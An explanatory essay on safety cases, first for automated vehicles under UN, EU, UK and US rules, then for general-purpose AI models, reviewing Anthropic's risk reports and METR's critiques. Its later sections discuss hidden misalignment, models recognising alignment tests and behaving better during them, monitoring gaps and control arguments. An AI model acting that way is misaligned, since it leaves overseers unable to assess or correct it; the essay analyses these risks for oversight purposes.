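An authority can check parts of the safety management system from documents. Under wording listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a catalogue of vehicle regulations and drafts, the authority would verify that the maker's safety policy sets out principles and objectives, recognises the risks of automated driving, describes who is responsible for safety, gives evidence of commitment and explains how the company involves its staff. A company could write such a policy quickly, so an auditor would learn more by asking when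 somebody last used it to stop a software release and how the company treated that person afterwards.

The authority has more discretion over the safety case and the tests. It may accept simulator results if the maker gives good enough reasons to trust them. It can also require audits, demonstrations or further tests, as Sidley explains, so it doesn't have to rely on the file alone. These powers matter most if the authority chooses the tests itself, because a demonstration on a route that the maker has rehearsed for months would add little evidence.

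### Gaps that appeared after adoption

In September 2026 the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 that had no matching provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that had no matching requirement. It asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its paper. Until somebody settles this, each authority has to decide for itself how to check some of the requirements. Assessors using DO-178C have a similar problem when an objective has no stated reason.

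Japan raised the question of *end-to-end* systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. These systems rely less on detailed maps and may be cheaper to deploy, but their decisions are harder to understand and reproduce, and the cause of an accident is harder to find. Their safety cases are also harder to divide into parts. The shuttle's safety case has separate claims about detecting pedestrians and braking for them. An end-to-end shuttle might have no separate detector to test, so its maker would have to support a single, much larger claim about the whole drive.

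The Netherlands proposed an *AI management system*, a set of company procedures for data, model development, testing and updates. One purpose is to avoid special tests for AI products and new approvals for model updates. That would save makers and authorities a lot of work, but good procedures don't guarantee that every update is an improvement. If authorities stop approving updates, they should at least receive the test results for each one.

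Remote assistance also raises open questions. Many automated vehicles can ask remote staff for information when they are stuck, while still driving themselves. The UK suggested that the rules might need to cover what the automated driving system (ADS) does when that help doesn't arrive. The maker of the shuttles would need to explain how it would handle a mobile network failure that stops several of them at once.

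Monitoring depends on measurements that give warning before anyone is hurt. The European Commission presented a test of two such measures on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The test scored how well each measure distinguished crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.832. These are good scores, but crashes are so rare that both measures will still give many false alarms. Both also depend on the vehicle detecting what is in front of it, so a shuttle that fails to detect a child may not record a short distance.

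### Why there is no pass mark

Regulation 185 requires an ADS to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but doesn't specify how many crashes such a driver has. Proposed guidance text, described in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have the maker explain how it interprets and applies this requirement. The maker could compare the ADS with a model of a human driver in the same situations, check the vehicle's behaviour against a description of good driving, or combine the two. The text is based on the assumption that no single approach is better.

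Britain has considered a numerical safety target and rejected it, at least for now. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same standard, that of a "careful and competent" driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the principles for applying the act, discusses requiring automated vehicles to cause a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to perform like the safest few percent of them.

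The department gives three main reasons against a target. Early fleets will be too small for statistically meaningful results. The benchmark is uncertain because risk differs between types of road, some collisions are missing from the official statistics, and some police forces have had trouble with their data. Collision figures also become available too late to help with the first approval.

The first and third reasons are strong. The shuttles would need to run for 200 years without a death to demonstrate the European Union's indicative fatality rate, so requiring that demonstration for approval would amount to a ban. The second reason is weaker, since any comparison with human drivers needs a benchmark, whether or not the law puts a number on it. Without a number, two authorities can also approve vehicles with very different risks under the same legal wording.

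An expected crash rate could still be useful after approval. An authority could publish the rate, together with the evidence that would make it restrict or withdraw the vehicles. It would then have committed to acting on that evidence before the town came to depend on the shuttles.

### From good driving to safe driving

Britain's draft sets ten principles instead of a target. They include obeying traffic law, controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, adapting to weather and behaving predictably. The department reasons that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, automated vehicles as a group will be as safe as such drivers. The whole approach depends on this reasoning. The department deserves credit for putting it in writing, but the consultation gives little evidence for it.

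The same reasoning works fairly well for people. An examiner who watches a learner drive for less than an hour can assume that the learner will recognise a horse, a flooded road or a child in fancy dress, though none appeared during the test. The examiner can't assume this about software, because the shuttle could drive past a hundred pedestrians without error during the test and its detector could still miss one in nine of the half-hidden children at dusk. A driving test for self-driving vehicles therefore needs to be supplemented with tests chosen to expose the weaknesses of their software.

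The examiner's standard can be more or less strict. The Dutch authority RDW is considering a standard for automated lane keeping. As the Department for Transport describes it, the careful and competent driver would be someone good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. This is stricter than passing an ordinary driving test and much easier to picture than a percentile, but it still describes a human driver.

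In an earlier British consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported the standard and 39 percent opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one and others because they doubted that the vehicles could meet it. The department decided against a higher standard because nobody had defined one, and because requirements beyond the UN rules could delay vehicles that might save lives. The concern about delay depends on the vehicles being safer than the drivers they replace, which the approval is supposed to establish.

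### How the legal routes differ

| Rules | Who judges the safety case | Required level of safety | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | The authority that grants the approval | At least that of a competent and careful human driver | Adopted, but not in force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A member state's approval authority | No greater overall risk than comparable manual vehicles | In force |
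| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The approval authority, before a separate decision by the transport secretary | At least that of careful and competent human drivers | Passed, with draft principles published in June 2026 |
| UL 4600 | An independent assessor | The maker sets and defends its own criteria | Voluntary standard |
| US federal law | Nobody before sale | Compliance with the existing vehicle standards | Bills and voluntary guidance under discussion |

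The EU had a procedure of this kind four years before the UN did. In the recitals to Regulation 2022/1426, the European Commission says that automated driving is too complex to assess with performance requirements and tests alone. The manufacturer must therefore also submit documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. The authority checks whether the manufacturer's safety concept deals with the relevant traffic scenarios and hazards, then assesses the test results, especially those from simulation. After approval, it receives specified data from vehicles in use.

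EU authorities have somewhat more to judge a vehicle against than the UN rules provide. The EU regulation gives an indicative fatality rate and sets values for the traffic scenarios. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, has also written guidance on safety targets and acceptance criteria, though the manufacturer still chooses the criteria.

Britain separates two questions that the EU procedure combines. Type approval establishes whether the vehicle meets technical requirements, including the UN rules once they apply. The transport secretary then decides whether it can drive "safely and legally" on British roads without a human monitoring it. After that, the government must assess how the whole automated fleet performs and publish a report every year. The act also provides for independent investigation of incidents, one of the concerns road-safety campaigners raised about Tesla's Dutch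 approval.

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was its main author. It gives long lists of topics, and the maker must cover each relevant one in the safety case or justify leaving it out. Such a list might have led somebody working on the shuttles to think of parked vans. The standard sets no pass marks and prescribes no particular technology. An assessor independent of the development team reviews the safety case.

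The standard also attaches *safety performance indicators* to claims in the safety case. Suppose the shuttles' maker claims that a pedestrian will step out less than 10 metres ahead of a shuttle at most once in 1,000 hours. If the logs show five such events in 1,000 hours, the claim is false and the maker must revise the argument, even if every shuttle stopped in time. Tracking these indicators is more useful than counting crashes, because the maker can find a mistaken assumption before it leads to a death.

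### The American position

UL 4600 is voluntary in the United States, since no federal rule requires a safety case. States may impose their own conditions, and California requires permits for driverless cars. The federal government supported the UN rules but has not yet made them part of American law. Adopting them would be awkward because a maker cannot certify by itself that a regulator would find its argument convincing.

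NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving, and opened a consultation on 31 July 2026. Possible chapters include safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and roadworks. Comments are due by 31 July 2027, so a final version will take some time.

Much of the other federal work removes obstacles to vehicles without steering wheels or pedals. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examines how 81 existing safety standards apply to such designs. Makers can also apply for exemptions from the standards, normally for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), by the American law firm Covington, calls the exemption process a long-standing roadblock for makers and reports numerous bills that could reform it or create a federal framework for automated vehicles. Easier exemptions would let more driverless vehicles onto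 the road, but the other provisions Congress puts in the law would determine whether the public gets a written safety argument in return.

State officials have supported the UN approach. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, told NHTSA that it favours performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. That leaves open how to measure performance before a vehicle enters service.

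### Waymo's argument for its cars

Waymo's driverless taxis are already in commercial service, so the company has had to decide for itself how safe is safe enough. It has published more about that decision than most of its competitors. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò and colleagues at Waymo (2023) describe a safety case whose top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. They divide hazards into three groups:

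- *Architectural* hazards come from the vehicle's design and equipment, such as a sensor that fails.
- *Behavioural* hazards come from how the vehicle drives, even when every part works.
- *In-service operational* hazards come from running the vehicles as a public service, such as a passenger opening a door into traffic.

The company sets acceptance criteria for these hazards and checks them with several methods. Some criteria apply to totals, such as the predicted rate of crashes above a certain severity. Others apply to individual events, because a low total could hide one kind of reckless behaviour. The safety case must also show that the criteria are sufficient together and that the methods for checking them are reliable. This part of the safety case resembles the confidence argument that safety engineers recommend.

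*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a Waymo paper from 2025, applies the approach to new software releases. Before a release, staff consider criteria including predicted collision risk, tests of collision avoidance and cybersecurity. The paper also discusses how the company should make and govern the final decision. It describes the kinds of criteria but doesn't publish the thresholds, so outsiders can judge whether the criteria are sensible but not whether the thresholds are strict enough.

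Waymo's collision avoidance tests compare its software with a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always looks at the danger, which is one practical definition of a "careful" driver. Scanlon and colleagues (2022), also at Waymo, reconstructed fatal crashes from Arizona and put the model and the software each in the place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model avoided a crash in 62.5 percent of the 16 reconstructions and the software in 75 percent, a difference of only two crashes. The model is a demanding standard because few real drivers are always attentive. However, the comparison covers only situations in which another road user caused the trouble, and it takes place in Waymo's own simulator.

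### What the crash record shows

The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed Waymo research covering 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025. The cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark. They also had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists, and 82 percent fewer that injured motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury. The study used data that Waymo supplied, but insurers have their own reasons to record claims accurately.

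These results are impressive, and it is hard to think of a plausible error large enough to explain all of them, but the percentages are less exact than they look. If a hypothetical fleet had 2 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 13, the reduction would be 85 percent, but with so few crashes the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 44 to 98 percent. The fleet would almost certainly be safer than the benchmark, but the size of the improvement would be uncertain.

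Waymo's record up to January 2025 shows very little about deaths. At the American average that RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over the same 56.7 million miles. A fleet as deadly as the average driver would have had a 54 percent chance of killing nobody. Even a record with no deaths would have ruled out only death rates about five times the average or higher. Waymo has driven much further since then, and its fleet will eventually cover enough miles for a useful comparison. But the software will have changed many times by then, so Waymo will need to justify counting the miles driven with older versions.

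Serious injuries may be a poor substitute for deaths, even though the same crashes often cause both, because the known relationship between them comes from human driving. An automated car could avoid thousands of ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that is usually fatal, such as failing to recognise a person lying in the road. Counting deaths also requires a rule about blame. If a speeding driver hits a stationary robotaxi and dies, the crash belongs in the comparison only if the human benchmark also includes crashes into stationary cars.

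The Department for Transport notes that Waymo's results suggest an improvement on the average human driver, but the British standard is stricter, that of a careful and competent driver. The tenth draft principle would require comparisons to use similar places and British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's American record would be useful background in a British application but would not meet that principle by itself.

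### Objections from engineers and road-safety groups

The most common objection is that makers choose their own acceptance criteria. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) raised it in comments on a draft of the EU rules and asked for criteria based on recent accident data from the same area and type of service. Otherwise, for example, a maker of automated valet parking could justify its system by comparing it with decades-old national figures for many kinds of vehicle, even if the system made car parks more dangerous than they are now. ETSC also wanted the criteria set above the safety level of today's traffic.

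Under the UN's proposed guidance, makers should select and interpret data on human drivers appropriately, which partly addresses this problem. An authority can also refuse a poor comparison. But if no approach is presumed better than another, a maker will look for one that suits its vehicle. An authority could limit this by requiring the maker to agree on the comparison with it before the tests, as aviation authorities do with certification plans.

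Koopman objects to relying on averages at all, arguing in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and later work that a vehicle with fewer crashes overall may still be unacceptable if it drives negligently in some situations or moves risk onto vulnerable people. A good record would not excuse a bus driver who ignored a red light. Britain's sixth draft principle reflects this concern: makers should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users. For the shuttles, that group would be the children outside the school.

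A developer can reply that strict rules about single events may keep off the road a vehicle that would save many lives. This argument is serious when the vehicles reduce injuries as much as Waymo's appear to, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault in the software. It is usually better to keep the vehicles running where the fault doesn't matter and require a correction elsewhere.

The UN rules require a manufacturer to show its safety case to the approval authority, which is more than most American developers must do, but other road users may never see it. Manufacturers argue that a complete safety case contains trade secrets and could help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold sensor designs and source code, but an authority could still publish the top-level claims, acceptance criteria and main assumptions with every approval, along with the indicators that would show if any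 of these were wrong.

The last difficulty is staff expertise, because regulators usually know less about a product than the engineers who built it. The gap may be especially wide when a safety case depends on millions of simulated journeys. The UN rules require the authority that grants an approval to be competent. When Switzerland asked whether authorities that only receive another country's approval must be competent too, the British representative said they don't need to be.

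There is a good case for having one authority review each system, because one thorough review may be better than thirty hurried ones. But a maker can choose where to apply, so the approval system is only as strict as the least demanding authority willing to grant approvals. Authorities have set up workshops to share interpretations, and the first was held in October 2026. They could go further by letting specialists from several countries review each early application together.

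The UK and its vehicle approval agency have also considered approving the driving system separately from the vehicle. One team could then examine a system in depth, and makers of different vehicles could use the result. They also saw that a supplier might withhold information from the vehicle maker, and that it could be unclear which company is legally responsible. The shuttles' brakes, sensors and software have to work together, so someone would still need to assess them in combination.

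For vehicles that sometimes hand control back to a person, the safety argument also has to cover that person. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, points out that showing a vehicle can drive is different from ensuring that an ordinary driver knows how to use it. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC have proposed changes to the new rules for this reason. Under these changes, the automated driving system would give up control gradually during a handover and could take it back if the person was not driving safely. If the person was not ready in time, the vehicle would bring itself to a safer state. The changes would also clarify when a handover begins, which the adopted text doesn't clearly define.

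## Safety arguments for general-purpose AI models

Regulation 185 requires a safety argument about one kind of vehicle on roads that the manufacturer has described. A *general-purpose AI model*, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, has no single use for such an argument to cover. Its developer trains it on large amounts of text and other data, and customers then decide what to use it for. The town in the invented shuttle example could use one model to answer passengers' questions, schedule repairs and write software for the depot. A stranger could ask the same model for help breaking into the depot's computers.

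Engineers can't list the hazards of a product when they don't know how it will be used. The shuttles' operational design domain excludes snow and thick fog, but a model's context includes anything people type and every tool they connect to it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues add in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that developers discover what such a model can do after training it, rather than specifying this beforehand. Customers also often depend on a model that another company may update without notice. The town could assess its repair scheduler in May, and the supplier could replace the model by June.

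General-purpose AI models also have no agreed acceptance criterion. Britain's HSE limits the yearly chance of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people. California's law on the most advanced AI models defines catastrophic risk partly by harm on a similar scale, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident, but sets no limit on its probability. Developers describe the risk in words such as "low", which could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

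In the United States and the European Union, developers do not need official approval to release a general-purpose model. China is a partial exception, because companies must register public chatbots with the internet regulator, which mainly checks them for prohibited content. Approval before release would come late, since developers use their best models internally first. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, considers regularly assessing a whole company more promising than assessing each model at release.

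### Proposals for a safety case

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to adapt safety cases to such models in *Safety Cases*. They described four main types of argument that a developer could offer:

- *Inability:* the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- *Control:* it might be able to, but monitoring, restricted access and other safeguards would stop it.
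- *Trustworthiness:* it could get past the safeguards, but it behaves as its developers intend.
- *Deference:* other AI systems that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe.

They expected developers to move down this list as models became more capable. They also proposed that regulators read the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. This would give somebody the job of looking for defeaters.

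*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by York researchers including developers of AMLAS, starts from the setting in which people use the AI. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument covers privacy, fairness and other ethical concerns as well as safety, and makes the trade-offs between them explicit. An integrated argument connects the social, ethical and technical reasoning traceably, and a grounded one follows established safety practice, including attention to context. This approach would work fairly well for the town's repair scheduler, because someone can describe the depot, the mechanics and the consequences of a missed brake inspection. It would be harder for the model's developer, which would need to make the argument for millions of customers it knows little about.

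Lee and colleagues offer parts that developers can combine into a safety case. They classify the claims, arguments and evidence that appear in AI safety cases, and provide patterns for four recurring problems: capabilities that only testing reveals, the lack of a correct answer to compare with, frequent updates, and decisions that depend on a threshold. Their example is a system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Developers often have to argue that such a system is no worse than what it replaces, even though the officials who previously evaluated the bids were never certified.

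That kind of comparison resembles the French railway rule GAMAB, but it is riskier for general-purpose models if the baseline is a competitor's model. Every developer could then truthfully say that its model adds little to the existing danger, while the total danger from all the models kept growing. The patterns can help a reviewer notice that a safety argument depends on a comparison, but not determine whether the baseline was acceptable.

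### "The model cannot do it"

Developers have relied heavily on the inability argument, which looks the easiest to test. Written out, it has five premises:

1. To cause the harm, the model would have to perform certain tasks.
2. The test tasks are no harder than those.
3. The model failed the test tasks.
4. The testers got as much out of the model as anyone else could.
5. Nothing will make the model much better at these tasks before the next test.

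Only the third premise is a test result. The second matters because testers can't let a model carry out a real attack, so they use easier substitutes. A model that can't break into a simple practice network presumably can't break into a bank. But if a model succeeds on the practice network, testers can't tell from that whether it could break into a bank. They call a test *saturated* when models do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish them.

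The evidence for the fourth premise is easy to overestimate. Suppose a model fails all 38 tasks in a test. By the same reasoning as for failure-free driving, the testers can be 95 percent confident only that it would succeed on fewer than 7.6 percent of similar tasks. If the rate were that high, someone who could make 30 independent attempts would have about a 91 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Better tools or further training could raise that chance.

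In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not put an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the trend among earlier models, some poor decisions it saw Mythos 5 make, and a small amount of information from Anthropic. The judgment may well have been correct, but it no longer rested simply on the model failing tests.

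Harder tests buy less time than one might expect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of software task a model can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. Length here means how long a skilled person would take. If that continues, the growth over t months is

2^(t ÷ 3.6)

which is about tenfold in a year. Suppose that a model would become dangerous once it could handle tasks ten times as long as it can now. Its developer could rely on inability for about a year. If the danger began at tasks twenty times as long, the developer would gain only another 3.6 months.

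### Anthropic's argument and METR's review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. A model is *misaligned* if it has aims or habits its developers did not want. By August 2026, Anthropic rated catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

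The 186 pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contain something close to a safety case. The part on misalignment makes eight claims, in substance:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has found, is very unlikely.
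4. Severe hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts will probably do little harm.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. They are only somewhat likely to prevent one from the misalignment in claim 3.
7. The list of threats is good enough.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Claim 7 serves the same purpose as a claim that the shuttles' list of hazards is complete. Claim 3 rests on four lines of reasoning: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and tests of their alignment. Anthropic judges that each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion of "very unlikely" depends on combining them.

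How much the combination adds depends on whether the four lines of reasoning could share a flaw. Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds that the model has hidden misalignment and thinks each line of reasoning divides those odds by three. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2 percent. If all four depend on the same alignment tests, they may count for little more than one, which leaves a probability of about 25 percent. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it could undermine several of them at once. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, and it was METR's (2026) main disagreement with an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6.

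Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. The review might find mistakes, but it can't count as an independent check because Claude is the subject of the assessment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

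They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company had left out of the public version. This weakens claim 5, which depends on people or software noticing what a model is doing. One episode in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* involved AI agents that had access to sensitive resources and ran without monitoring or restrictions.

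METR's agreement is only modest evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report (METR, 2026). In that report, Anthropic concluded that models automating research and development posed very little risk of catastrophe, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the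 absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

### Why the reason matters to a certifier

The company and its reviewer agree that the risk was low, but a certifier should also consider why, because an approval applies to the months ahead. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, a somewhat more capable model may also be safe under them, but if it is low because the model isn't capable enough, the approval should lapse when a more capable model arrives. The trend that Kinniment and colleagues measured would imply that task length grows about two and a half times between the report's coverage date of 15 July and early December 2026.

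The reason for approval also determines what the authority should monitor afterwards. If it accepted claim 5, it would audit the monitoring system and ask for reports of missed incidents. If it accepted METR's reason, it would need new capability tests every few months, with harder tasks ready before models saturate the old ones. An authority that recorded Anthropic's argument but privately relied on METR's could spend its time checking safeguards that had little to do with its decision.

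A finding of low risk also means little if the methods would not have detected a higher risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assessment would conclude "low" 99 percent of the time when the risk is low and 70 percent of the time when it is high. The ratio that Bloomfield and Rushby use to weigh evidence is then only 1.4, so the conclusion should barely change anyone's mind. Even a correct answer from such a method is weak evidence that its next answer will be correct. Nobody has measured the real figures, which would require trying the method on models that researchers had deliberately made dangerous.

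A margin can disappear quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's other main autonomy risk, again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research in the August report. An AI developer writes its own limit, judges whether it has reached that limit, and can change it, whereas an aircraft maker can't revise the 10⁻⁹ limit halfway through a project.

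### What the law asks for

By late 2026 three American states had passed laws on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models. The laws apply mainly to large developers, which California and New York define as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Rule | Main duties | Kind of duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise risk assessments, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Document and process | In force since January 2026 |
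| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Document and process | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | Document and process, with an outside check | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Set criteria for acceptable risk, and justify to the EU's AI Office why the model meets them | Justified claim about risk | Voluntary way to comply with binding duties |

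SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is the closest it comes to regulating claims. A developer that calls a risk low must therefore be honest, but it doesn't have to show that the risk is low. New York's legislature originally went further with the RAISE Act, voting to forbid the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban, the part of the act most like an approval decision. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

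A law that holds developers to their own documents also gives them a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Wanting flexibility is reasonable when the science changes every few months, but a weaker framework leaves the state with less to enforce.

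Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). If auditors only check whether a developer followed its framework, they could give a clean report to a company whose framework permits too much risk. A year between audits is also a long time if capabilities grow tenfold in that period. The state laws may not last, because Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked in October, would override significant parts of them.

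Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model. The act's conformity assessment for high-risk systems doesn't apply to the models themselves. Developers can instead follow the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to define in advance how much risk is acceptable, include a safety margin, and go ahead only if the model meets those criteria. It must also send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

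That last requirement fits METR's objection, because a developer relying on an inability argument would have to say how much more capable the model could become before the argument failed. But the developer still chooses the criteria, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or withdraw it from the market. Whether the code works as a safety case will depend on how often the Commission's staff reject developers' justifications.

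### Helpful discipline or false assurance

Supporters of safety cases for these models argue that making claims explicit lets reviewers find the weak ones. METR's reviews are good evidence for this. Because Anthropic had separated its arguments about capability, alignment and safeguards, METR could accept the conclusion and say which part of the reasoning it rejected. A company that publishes only test scores and a statement that its model is safe gives reviewers much less to assess. Lee and colleagues add that a structured case lets people compare systems and update the argument as models change.

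Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks much of this is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims are still too general for anyone to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the alignment tests themselves. Cotra wants outside investigators to spend less effort verifying safety cases and more producing evidence, which they should publish so that other scientists can check their judgement.

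Anthropic has since given METR more access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access like an employee's and would publish its results. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and described what it could. Outsiders can see that the evaluators had good access, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust, as they do with Tesla's approval in the Netherlands.

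Some critics argue that evaluators' access doesn't matter unless they also have authority. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but the comparison fails on this last point because a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR has still repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's arguments, which a merely friendly evaluator would be unlikely to do, but it can't stop a release.

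Cotra's objection is the more serious one for safety cases as a method. A government could give an evaluator the power to refuse a model, but it can't create a reliable test for hidden misalignment by requiring one. Until researchers have such a test, a safety case for a leading model is more useful as a list of what to investigate next than as grounds for approval. The danger of false assurance comes mostly from the summary, because many more people will read that an independent reviewer agreed the risk was low than will read why. Reviewers could reduce this danger by giving, in the same sentence as the verdict, the reason for it and the level of capability at which they would withdraw it.
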